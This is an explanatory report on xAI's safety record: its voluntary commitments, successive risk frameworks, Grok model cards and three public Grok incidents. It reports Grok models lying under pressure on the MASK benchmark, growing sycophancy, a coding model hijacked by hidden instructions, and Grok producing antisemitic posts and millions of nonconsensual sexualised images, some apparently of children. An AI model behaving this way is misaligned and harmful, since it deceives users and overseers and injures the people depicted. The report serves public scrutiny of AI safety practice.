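# xAI's safety record and the weakest-link problem among frontier AI developers

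## What did AI developers promise, and what is xAI?

xAI is the American company that develops Grok, a family of AI models that the public knows mostly as a chatbot on the social network X. Elon Musk founded the company in March 2023. It is one of a small number of frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known of the others. When ChatGPT made such models popular, no American law obliged their makers to test them for dangerous abilities or to publish what they found. Governments asked instead for voluntary commitments: public promises about safety that no law obliges the company to make. xAI signed the main set of these promises in Seoul in May 2024, and later missed deadlines that it had accepted.

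One AI company's lapses can matter to all the others. In a weakest-link problem, which economists have modelled formally, the protection of a whole group depends mainly on its least careful member. For example, a dyke around low farmland protects every farm behind it only up to the height of its lowest stretch. If nine farmers each raise their stretch by a metre and the tenth does not, the water comes in at the tenth and floods all ten farms. AI development may fit this picture only in part. If every developer but one trains its models to refuse help with a biological weapon, a person who wants the weapon will go to the one that doesn't. But if a chatbot insults its own users, the users of rival chatbots are no worse off. It is therefore an open question whether one careless developer can undo the restraint of the rest, and the first step in answering it is to look at what the developers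 promised.

### Safety frameworks and model cards

A safety framework is a developer's written rules on which dangers it tests for, which results are unacceptable and what it does when they occur. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company tried it that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's comparison of them, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

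Most frameworks rely on conditional rules of the form "if the model can do X, we will do Y." One example is OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical weapons, in the version METR quotes. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it can give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what that person could do with the tools of 2021. OpenAI does not deploy such a model until safeguards have made the risk sufficiently small, and it applies stricter security while still developing the model. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it could carry out the whole process of making a biological threat through connected equipment without human help. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development,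 whether or not it plans to release the model.

A rule like this depends heavily on how OpenAI interprets "meaningful" and "sufficiently". OpenAI wrote the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The same is broadly true of the other frameworks, though they differ in how much they cover. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight. Three of the twelve set no capability thresholds.

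The companion document is the model card, which some developers call a system card. A developer publishes it with a model to report the model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, describes such reports as the industry standard for frontier models and says researchers and policymakers use them to judge how dangerous a model is. An outsider needs both documents because the framework describes the tests a company intends to run, such as testing for help with bioweapons, while the card reports whether the company ran them on a particular model and what it found.

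### The White House commitments of July 2023

The first large set of promises came from Washington. On 21 July 2023 President Biden gathered seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight promises, according to the official fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) (AGORA is an archive of policy documents on AI). Two of the eight bear directly on xAI's later record. The companies would test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, for risks such as biological and cyber attacks. They would also report publicly on what their systems can do, where they fall short, and which uses are appropriate or inappropriate. The other promises concerned:

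- the protection of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run;
- ways for outsiders to find and report flaws;
- the sharing of information about risks with governments and other companies;
- watermarks or similar marks on AI-generated content;
- research on societal risks such as bias and threats to privacy;
- the use of AI on large problems such as cancer and climate change.

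The White House (2023) secured the same kind of promises from eight more companies in September. Nolan notes that xAI did not join. Musk had announced the company nine days before the July ceremony, and it did not offer a product until November.

The promises were narrow even for the companies that signed them. Ee and O'Brien (2023), in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, point to the definition in the full text, which covers general-purpose models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Models such as GPT-4 marked that frontier in the summer of 2023, as Claims Journal (2023) reported, so most of the pledge applied only to more powerful models. Read literally, the definition lets a company build a model as capable as GPT-4 and owe very little, which benefits a newcomer trying to catch up. The promises were also unenforceable, as VentureBeat pointed out when the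 companies made them.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Ten months later, xAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the "Seoul commitments"), which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 at a summit on AI safety in Seoul. Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American: xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven were Mistral AI, Cohere, Samsung Electronics, Naver, Zhipu.ai, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Four more companies joined later.

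The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), closes the gap in the White House definition. It covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a developer that has only just caught up is inside. The signatories undertook eight numbered duties, of which the first four carry most of the weight:

- They assess the risks of a frontier model before they deploy it and, as appropriate, before and during training.
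- They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduce it. They explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would cross them.
- They describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds, including security for the weights of unreleased models.
- They lay down in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, where no safeguard can bring the risk down, they do not develop or deploy the model at all.

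The companies' remaining promises were to keep improving their methods, assign staff and money to the work, be open with the public about how they carry it out, and explain what part outsiders play in checking them.

In the opening paragraphs of the text, the signatories also affirm that they will follow current best practice, including internal and external testing, work toward information sharing, security for model weights, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labels for AI-generated images and sound, and public reports on capabilities and limitations. The full list covers all eight subjects of the 2023 White House commitments, some in almost the same words. xAI did not join the 2023 commitments, but by signing in Seoul, it accepted most of their substance, including the promise of public reporting that a model card normally fulfils.

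Each signatory was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit in the series, held in Paris in February 2025. Lawyers at Freshfields also read the text as requiring the thresholds themselves to be public before that summit, which gave the companies a little under nine months.

A signatory that missed the date faced no penalty. The companies describe their commitments as voluntary, and the text contains no fines, inspections or procedure for removing a company from the list. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, so a company that sets them high can keep its promise while running risks that another signatory would call intolerable. A company may change its approach later if it explains the change publicly. It may also withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets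 out of proportion to the benefit to society. Because companies have so much discretion, the firmest tests of compliance are rather crude, such as whether a company published a framework with thresholds on time and a report with each new model.

xAI was not the only signatory with a late or missing framework. Twenty companies eventually signed, but METR counted only twelve published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an older index, lists Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI as signatories with no framework, IBM with only a summary of its existing practices, and xAI with a draft. But the same index lists published frameworks for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, xAI's most direct American rivals. They are the fairer comparison, since xAI says it competes at the frontier.

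### xAI and its idea of a safe model

Musk announced xAI on 12 July 2023. Metz and McBride (2023) reported in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* that its mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe". The founding team had twelve members, including Musk, and some of them had worked on AI at OpenAI, Google or Microsoft.

Since 2014, Musk has called AI an existential threat to humanity and campaigned for stricter regulation of it. *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* (Pastis, 2023), an article on the founding of xAI, quotes his best-known warning in its headline. In March 2023, the month he founded xAI, Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in the development of the most advanced AI systems, according to Silicon UK's *Elon Musk Launches AI Startup xAI* (2023).

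He reconciled the two by saying that he would build a safer kind of AI. He said other developers were training their models to be politically correct, and that a model that misleads people for the sake of politeness or politics would be dangerous, like HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. xAI would try to grow a "maximally curious" AI rather than explicitly program morality into it. Musk argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would be "pro-humanity", Information Age reported. He used the term "truth-seeking" in April 2023 for a planned rival to Google's and Microsoft's chatbots, and was still using it in July 2026, when he called the new Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking", according to Axios' *Scoop* on the release.

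xAI applied this philosophy by building a chatbot that refuses less. *Announcing Grok* (2023), its launch post that November, advertised a "rebellious streak" and a readiness to answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". For comparison, Fortune (2023) asked ChatGPT what it would not answer, and it named political bias or propaganda, conspiracy theories and "nonsensical content". But xAI's announcement also promised, as CryptoSlate reported, to work towards reliable safeguards against "catastrophic forms of malicious use".

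Refusing less is compatible with the Seoul commitments, at least on paper. The frameworks they call for concern severe risks, and a developer can let its chatbot be rude, partisan or tasteless without crossing any threshold for weapons or cyber attacks. Musk's argument looks weak, though, on whether truth-seeking can replace a safety framework. A developer can hope its model is curious and honest, but a perfectly honest answer to a question about how to cultivate a pathogen is the kind of output that OpenAI's "High" threshold is meant to catch. The developer has to test the model to find out whether it will give that answer. Musk may be right that a model trained to mislead is more dangerous in the long run, but xAI would still need those tests.

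### One company under several names

xAI began as a public-benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that pursue a stated public good alongside profit, and had given up that status by May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. In March 2025 it merged with X, the former Twitter, which Musk already owned. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026 in a deal that put the reported value of the combined firm at $1.25 trillion, according to Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*. People familiar with the matter put xAI's part of that at $250 billion, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). SpaceX then listed its shares on 12 June 2026 and raised $75 billion, in what Bloomberg Government's *What to Know About SpaceX’s Record-Breaking IPO* (2026) describes as the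 largest stock-market debut in history. Since that day the developer of Grok has been part of a publicly traded company.

xAI's name changed along with its owners. In July 2026 it became SpaceXAI, a name that Musk had revealed in May, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). On 4 October, after President Trump had begun to press for the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", Musk agreed on X to a user's suggestion that the company become SpaceXSI. Jalopnik's *Why SpaceXAI Is Rebranding As SpaceXSI* (2026) reproduces the exchange. The company's X account, website and privacy policy soon used the name SpaceX Super Intelligence. This report uses "xAI" for the maker of Grok throughout, whatever the company called itself at the time.

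## Did xAI keep its safety promises?

xAI had two deadlines in the first half of 2025, and some press reports have run them together. Under the Seoul commitments it owed the public a safety framework, thresholds included, by the Paris summit of February 2025. It then set itself a date of 10 May for replacing its draft with a finished version. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, correctly reported that xAI had missed the May date, which the watchdog group The Midas Project had noticed. But he placed the publication of the draft at a Seoul summit in February, and the Seoul summit had met nine months before that. xAI missed its own deadline outright. Whether it met the Seoul deadline depends on what counts as a framework.

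### Four versions of the framework

On 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, xAI (2025) published an eight-page *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* and promised an update within three months. xAI listed six tests of knowledge that could help with biological or cyber attacks, and for each it gave the limit as "X%" with an example figure beside it. It wrote that safeguards would be adequate "only if" Grok stayed within the stated limits. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which poses practical problems from virology laboratories, the example limit was 15%. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% in their own specialities, and the best models of January 2025 reached 35.4%. A 15% limit would have been demanding, because Grok would have needed safeguards strong enough to push its score below the expert average. But xAI left the actual limits to a later version, so for the time being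 no test result blocked a release.

The draft also exempted every model that xAI had. It applied only to future systems "not currently in development", which excluded Grok 3, released a week later. It also excluded Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast, which began training in about September 2024, according to a training data disclosure that xAI published in December 2025. The first model that the draft could have covered was Grok 4.1, released in November 2025. xAI published the draft by the Seoul deadline, but it set no thresholds.

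The finished *xAI Risk Management Framework*, which xAI (2025) dated 20 August 2025, came 102 days after the company's own deadline. It applied to current models and made release conditional on two results:

- Grok must answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" questions on biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.
- Grok must give dishonest answers on fewer than 1 in 2 questions of MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model, under pressure, states something that contradicts what it otherwise says it believes.

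xAI dropped the draft's limits on dangerous knowledge. It still ran VCT and similar tests, but no score would stop a release. There is a decent case for limiting a model's answers rather than its knowledge, since a model needs knowledge of biology to help honest biologists. xAI identified the steps where a would-be attacker is most likely to get stuck, such as getting round controls on laboratory supplies or growing a virus in animal cells, and filtered conversations about them. It set no limit for cyber attacks, on the grounds that independent testers had found its models weaker at hacking than a human professional.

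Other changes are harder to defend. xAI removed the sentence that tied adequate safeguards to the thresholds, but kept the draft's exception for some releases whose expected benefits might outweigh the risks that a benchmark identified. It also weakened its promises about emergencies. In the draft, xAI "would immediately notify" the authorities of an imminent catastrophe, whereas in the August version it "may" notify them if it decides this is warranted.

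xAI (2025) wrote the next version, the *xAI Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* of 30 December 2025, to comply with California's new law on such documents. Both limits survived. xAI adopted the law's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, where its own had started at more than 100 deaths. It also added regular audits and a review of dangers such as "oversight evasion" before its staff use a new model widely.

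xAI (2026) dropped both limits in the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, which no longer mentions MASK. xAI now says it will develop, sell or use a model only if it has judged the risks "acceptable" after assessing four kinds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. In some ways this is stricter than before. The condition covers development as well as release, the exception for expected benefits is gone, and xAI concedes that frontier models can already give attackers meaningful help with hacking. But xAI refers to "risk tiers" and thresholds without stating any, and gives no reason for dropping its two earlier thresholds. The June 2026 version is therefore further from the Seoul promise on thresholds than the August 2025 one.

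### How xAI applied its two limits

The MASK limit lasted a little over ten months, and xAI exceeded it in the second week. Seeing how requires a closer look at the test. MASK has 1,000 questions, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) sets out the procedure in three steps. The tester first puts the model in a situation where a lie would be useful. The prompt might, for example, ask it to write a press statement in which a company denies a fault in its product. The tester then asks about the fault in a neutral setting to learn what the model believes, and finally compares the two answers. The score is

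dishonesty rate = (questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it) ÷ (all questions).

Evasive answers do not count as lies, and neither do answers to questions on which the model has no settled belief. The rate can therefore understate how often a model lies. Suppose a model has no settled belief on 200 of the 1,000 questions and contradicts its beliefs on 480 of the other 800. Its rate is 48%, which passes, although it lied on 60% of the questions where it could have.

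A limit of 50% was lenient. xAI had used the same figure as an example in the February draft. Grok 4, its best model at the time, scored 43% in a model card with the same date as the August framework, so the product xAI was selling already met the new limit.

On 28 August 2025, eight days after the date of the framework, xAI launched Grok Code Fast 1, a small, cheap model for writing software (TechDevNotes, *Grok Code Fast 1*). xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, while the limit requires a rate below 50%. The card does not mention the limit. The Information reported in its headline that xAI had broken its safety policy.

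xAI's defence, in the card itself, is that the limit does not fit a coding model. It built Grok Code Fast 1 for programming tasks and did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant, so it saw no serious concern in the result. It also offered a partial explanation: its safety training had taught the model to answer everything except requests with a clear intent to do something prohibited.

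One problem with this defence is that the August framework makes the MASK limit a condition for "system deployment" and has no exemption for coding models. xAI also says in the same card that it ran the general safety tests on Grok Code Fast 1 because customers can use it as a general-purpose chat model. Honesty matters in programming too, since a coding agent that falsely claims to have fixed a fault can do real damage, and by 2026 xAI was testing its models for this kind of claim. If a developer can set a limit aside whenever it sees no serious concern, the limit is closer to a guideline. xAI might have done better to invoke the exception for releases whose benefits outweigh a benchmark's risks, but it did not.

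So xAI broke its own rule on any plain reading. The breach probably did little harm, since Grok Code Fast 1 scored much lower than Grok 4 on knowledge of dangerous subjects (28.7% on VCT, against 60%). The card also reports a test in which attackers took over the model with hidden instructions 26.9% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4. That looks more worrying for a coding agent, and the framework set no limit on it.

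A later model, Grok 4 Fast, met the limit when it reasoned before answering (47%) but exceeded it when it did not (63%), according to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page for customers who use the model through Microsoft's cloud. The framework does not specify which mode counts. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4.1 passed in both modes, at 49% with reasoning and 46% without. But the 49% pass is very narrow. If the 1,000 questions are treated as a random sample of all possible questions, the standard error is √(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 46% to 52%.

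Grok 4.1 also did worse than its predecessor, Grok 4. It lied more, both with and without reasoning. xAI wrote that honesty training had reduced the model's lying, which may be true compared with the same model before that training. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, rose from 7% to 19% with reasoning and 23% without. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* suggests that xAI's push for a more empathetic model may have made it more eager to please.

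Some critics thought the limit was based on the wrong measure anyway. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues its own goals against its developer's wishes. This seems to me a fair criticism of the limit, though not of MASK itself.

A model that writes a false press statement on request is doing what its user wants, while the danger in question is a model that deceives the people in charge of it. A low score on MASK would be weak evidence about that danger. The critique appeared again a week later as a newsletter, also titled *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, with an added note that xAI had not replied.

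The limit on restricted questions is harder to check. The cards for Grok 4 and Grok Code Fast 1 describe the filters on biology and chemistry but give no result for the 1-in-20 limit. The Grok 4.1 card has the first relevant figures. The filter missed 3% of direct questions on restricted biology and none on chemistry, both within the limit. When testers added text designed to confuse the filter, it missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry questions. The framework does not specify whether the limit applies to such attempts. Grok can still refuse a question that the filter misses, so the share it answered may have been lower.

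### Model cards from Grok 3 to Grok 4.6

The table lists Grok 3 and the later releases with a confirmed card, so it omits Grok 4.3. Card dates are those printed on the cards, and a dash marks an unconfirmed entry.

| Model | Launch | Model card | Delay | Dangerous-capability tests reported | Outside safety testing reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 17 Feb 2025 | None by 20 Aug 2025 | Over 180 days | None | None |
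| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 Aug 2025 | 42 days | Biology, chemistry, cyber, persuasion | Cyber, by an unnamed third party |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 28 Aug 2025 | 26 Aug 2025 | None | Biology, chemistry, cyber | None |
| Grok 4 Fast | Sept 2025 | By 17 Nov 2025 | Two months at most | Biology, cyber | – |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 Nov 2025 | 17 Nov 2025 | None | Biology, chemistry, cyber, persuasion | None |
| Grok 4.20 | – | 7 Apr 2026 | – | – | – |
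| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days | Biology, chemistry, cyber | None |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 Aug 2026 | 12 Aug 2026 | None | Biology, cyber | – |

Grok 4 is the most serious case. xAI released it in July 2025 without a model card, and outsiders could not tell whether the company had tested it for dangerous abilities. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, said that it had. Nolan reported his statement correctly, but Benzinga reported the opposite. Hendrycks knows the subject well, having co-authored both MASK and VCT, but he said only that xAI had run tests and did not give the results.

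xAI published those results six weeks later. Grok 4 scored 60% on VCT through the developer interface and 71% in the consumer version, about three times the expert average. It also beat experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, by 47% to 38%. xAI called biology the area of highest concern. It ran these tests with the safeguards off, so they measured the model's knowledge rather than what it would tell users. xAI judged the overall risk to be low with its filters and instructions in place. That may be right, but the model card describes the safeguards in August and doesn't establish which of them were running on 9 July. During those six weeks, customers had access to a model with expert-level scores in virology, and the only public assurance that anyone had checked it was an adviser's word.

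A published model card can also be wrong. In August 2025, xAI reported that Grok 4 had answered almost none of several thousand harmful requests in six languages. The Grok 4.1 card later disclosed that a settings error had limited the earlier tests to the English requests. On the multilingual requests, Grok 4.1 answered 7% with reasoning and 5% without. xAI deserves credit for correcting the mistake openly, but it had gone unnoticed for three months, and an outside tester with access to the same requests might have caught it sooner.

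### What the Grok 4.5 card contains

xAI began selling Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026 without a model card. *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, so articles from the week of the release that report no card are now out of date. xAI revised the card on 20 July and extended it to 28 pages, of which 14 cover results on coding, engineering, office work and similar tasks, and eight cover safety results. xAI writes that the card's primary purpose is to show customers where the model is most useful.

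Grok 4.5 continued the rise in biology scores since Grok 4, with 65.5% on VCT and 90.9% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge. xAI calls this knowledge "sub-threshold" and concludes that it would give limited help to "an already-trained actor". Neither the card nor the framework then in force gives the threshold. The conclusion also leaves out people without training, the group that OpenAI's "High" threshold covers. With its safeguards on, Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of dangerous biology questions and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry questions. If these questions are similar to the restricted set of 2025, Grok 4.5 would have met the old 1-in-20 limit, so it is odd that xAI dropped that limit.

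The Grok 4.5 card goes further on cyber attacks than earlier cards did. It includes CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce crashes and build working attacks from known software flaws. Grok 4.5 succeeded in 80.4% of cases with its safeguards off. In a separate test with the safeguards on, it complied with 7.8% of harmful or borderline hacking requests. xAI argues that Grok's hacking ability is most useful to defenders. In 2025 xAI justified its light safeguards by comparing Grok with human professionals, but the new card contains no such comparison.

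The two versions of the card, six days apart, differ in ways that affect how much it can be trusted. In the first, Grok 4.5 led the CyberGym ranking and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored zero because it refused the tasks. In the revision, xAI used the figures its rivals had measured without safeguards, and Grok 4.5 came third. xAI reported identical scores on a test of hazardous knowledge in both versions, but described the safeguards as on in the first and off in the revision. The revision also seems to have introduced a mistake. Grok's score on a web-search test changed from 85.3% to 38.4%, and the results for Grok and Opus on that test now match, to the decimal, their results on an unrelated test of database predictions.

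xAI's June 2026 framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks, but the Grok 4.5 card omits the persuasion test included in the Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 cards. For loss of control, xAI promises to test its models in "controlled sandboxes", but the card reports no results from such tests. It does report how well Grok 4.5 can help to train and evaluate new versions of itself, but presents this as a selling point rather than a risk. The card also omits the hijacking test on which Grok Code Fast 1 did badly, although xAI describes Grok 4.5 as highly agentic, meaning able to carry out long tasks on its own. It names no outside firm that tested safety, though outside firms ran several of the coding and office benchmarks.

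xAI still tests for dishonesty with MASK, but now uses a variant called "MASK-Rectified". Grok 4.5 has a dishonesty rate of 0.67%, compared with 49% for Grok 4.1. Much of the drop may come from the change in scoring, because the new version does not count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This is a sensible correction, since a model that writes lines for a fictional swindler is not deceiving anyone. But xAI did not publish Grok 4.5's score under the old rules as well, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop comes from better behaviour and how much from more lenient scoring. xAI also calls the result an indicator "rather than a pass/fail result".

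### What improved and what did not

xAI has become much faster at publishing. Grok 3 had no card after six months and Grok 4 waited six weeks, while Grok 4.6 had a card with the date of its launch. The company now claims, in xAI's *Trust & Safety*, that it publishes detailed cards for each of its frontier models. That was false of Grok 3 but is a fair description of most releases since the autumn of 2025. The safeguards have developed as well. In 2025 xAI relied heavily on written instructions that told Grok to be honest and to refuse crimes. By April 2026, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), it was also using a second model during training to judge how harmful Grok's behaviour was and to lower its reward accordingly. This should be harder for a user to undo than an instruction.

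xAI has published safety results quickly but not always accurately. It revised the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) after five days, and the changes included corrected results for MASK, self-harm and hacking requests. Some of the safety figures available on launch day were therefore wrong. xAI listed the corrections openly, which is better practice than its silent changes to the Grok 4.5 card.

Outside scrutiny of xAI appears to have shrunk. In 2025 the company cited third-party tests of Grok's hacking ability and named SecureBio, the RAND Corporation and the American standards agency NIST among those who had helped it decide which biological information to restrict. Its June 2026 framework names no such partners. The scores are also hard to compare over time, because xAI had modified the MASK test by the time it published the Grok 4.20 model card, while the limit based on the original test was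 still in force.

The largest loss in the June 2026 framework is the numeric limits. They were lenient, and xAI ignored one of them almost at once, but anyone could see this by comparing the earlier framework with the model card. A model released by xAI today with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% would not break any limit in the June 2026 framework.

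## What went wrong with Grok in public?

Grok became notorious for unprompted political monologues, praise of Hitler and sexualised pictures of real people. Neither of the numeric limits in xAI's 2025 framework covered these failures. The three incidents had different causes, and those causes matter more than the offensiveness of the output when judging whether xAI could control a more dangerous system.

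### The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X began answering unrelated questions with remarks about attacks on white farmers in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes a case in which a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, and Grok supplied them and then brought up the attacks on farmers. The replies continued for a few hours.

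xAI explained them the next day. At about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, somebody had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before it reads a user's message. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI called the change unauthorised and said it had bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company reversed the change, promised checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and published its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It did not say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted.

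By xAI's account, this was a failure of change control, which requires a second person to approve an edit before it reaches customers. The model followed its instructions. But xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). If staff could make such changes twice in about three months, xAI probably expected them to follow the review process but did not enforce it.

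### The "MechaHitler" posts of July 2025

Musk announced on 4 July 2025 that Grok had improved "significantly". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that xAI added a line to its published prompt that weekend telling the chatbot not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". An update to Grok's code went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and by the next day Grok was praising Hitler, calling itself "MechaHitler" and making insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers told Musk that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

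xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and paused Grok's replies. The faulty update had been live for 16 hours. The company launched Grok 4 the following day.

xAI's explanation changed over the week. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put some of the blame on users. On 12 July the Grok team apologised and blamed the update, which had fed the chatbot outdated instructions. The team said it had deleted the old code and rebuilt the surrounding system, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The same day Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the foundation model, the underlying model that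 the prompt steers. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces his post.

The last two explanations are compatible. Willison (2025) reports in *Grok 4* that the outdated instructions included "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". A model could follow that instruction by being rude, without endorsing Nazism. Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison, argued that small prompt changes do not make other companies' models racist, so the weakness must lie partly in how xAI had trained Grok. Musk's remark about the foundation model supports this argument. The instructions probably triggered the behaviour, and Grok's training did little to prevent it.

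The measures xAI took in May did not help. The company had tightened its review of prompt edits, but a code change introduced these instructions. It had also published its prompts for outsiders to inspect, but Willison found that they did not include the instructions xAI now blamed.

Testing before release might have caught the fault, since users ran into it within a day. It might also have caught two faults in Grok 4 that xAI corrected only after the launch. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web, found the MechaHitler meme and answered with that. When they asked what it thought, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said on the subject, according to the company statement that Nolan quotes. A tester who spent an afternoon chatting with Grok 4 might well have asked both questions.

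### The sexualised images of winter 2025–26

In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X. Any user could ask Grok to alter a photo somebody else had posted, and Grok would publish the result under the original post. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Between that day and 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Many showed real women whom users had asked Grok to undress or put in bikinis, and some appeared to show children.

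xAI was silent at first. News reports quoted an apology from Grok for an image of two girls who looked between 12 and 16, but the chatbot had written it at a user's request, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out. X limited the image tools to paying users on 8 January, eight days after Musk's post. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Even then the fix was partial. Grok's account still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the restrictions did not reach its separate app and website. A day after the announcement, 29 of 101 sexualised images of children that researchers had identified were still online, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

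Several teams counted the images independently. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* breaks down a sample drawn by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examines an earlier set for the research group AI Forensics. The Guardian reported on a smaller study by a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin.

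| Count | Period | Sample and method | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 Jan | 525,000 images; one AI model picked out women, another judged sexual content; staff checked a selection | At least 41% sexualised women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 29 Dec–8 Jan | Random sample of 20,000 images; AI-assisted analysis | 65% sexualised, or about 3 million; 101 images of children, or about 23,000 |
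| Bouchaud | 25 Dec–1 Jan | 20,000 images; Google's Gemini classified them; manual check of 100 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| Trinity College Dublin | – | About 500 posts | Nearly three-quarters asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors |

The estimate by Conger and colleagues is the safest for the overall scale because it rests on by far the largest sample and leaves out men and children. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) separately counted about 6,700 suggestive or undressed images an hour over 24 hours in early January, close to the 8,300 an hour that the 1.8 million works out to.

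CCDH's figure of 3 million is looser because it counts images of anyone in underwear or swimwear. The group did not look at the original photos or determine whether the people in them had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. CCDH is also an opponent of Musk, who sued it in 2023. But evidence from other sources strongly suggests that consent was often missing. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok, on any subject, were written under another person's post.

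The estimate for children is the least certain. If CCDH's sample was random, sampling error alone puts the total between about 19,000 and 28,000, and judging age from an altered picture adds more error. Bouchaud checked the apparent minors by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing. That is a lower rate than CCDH's, though most of Bouchaud's sample predates the surge.

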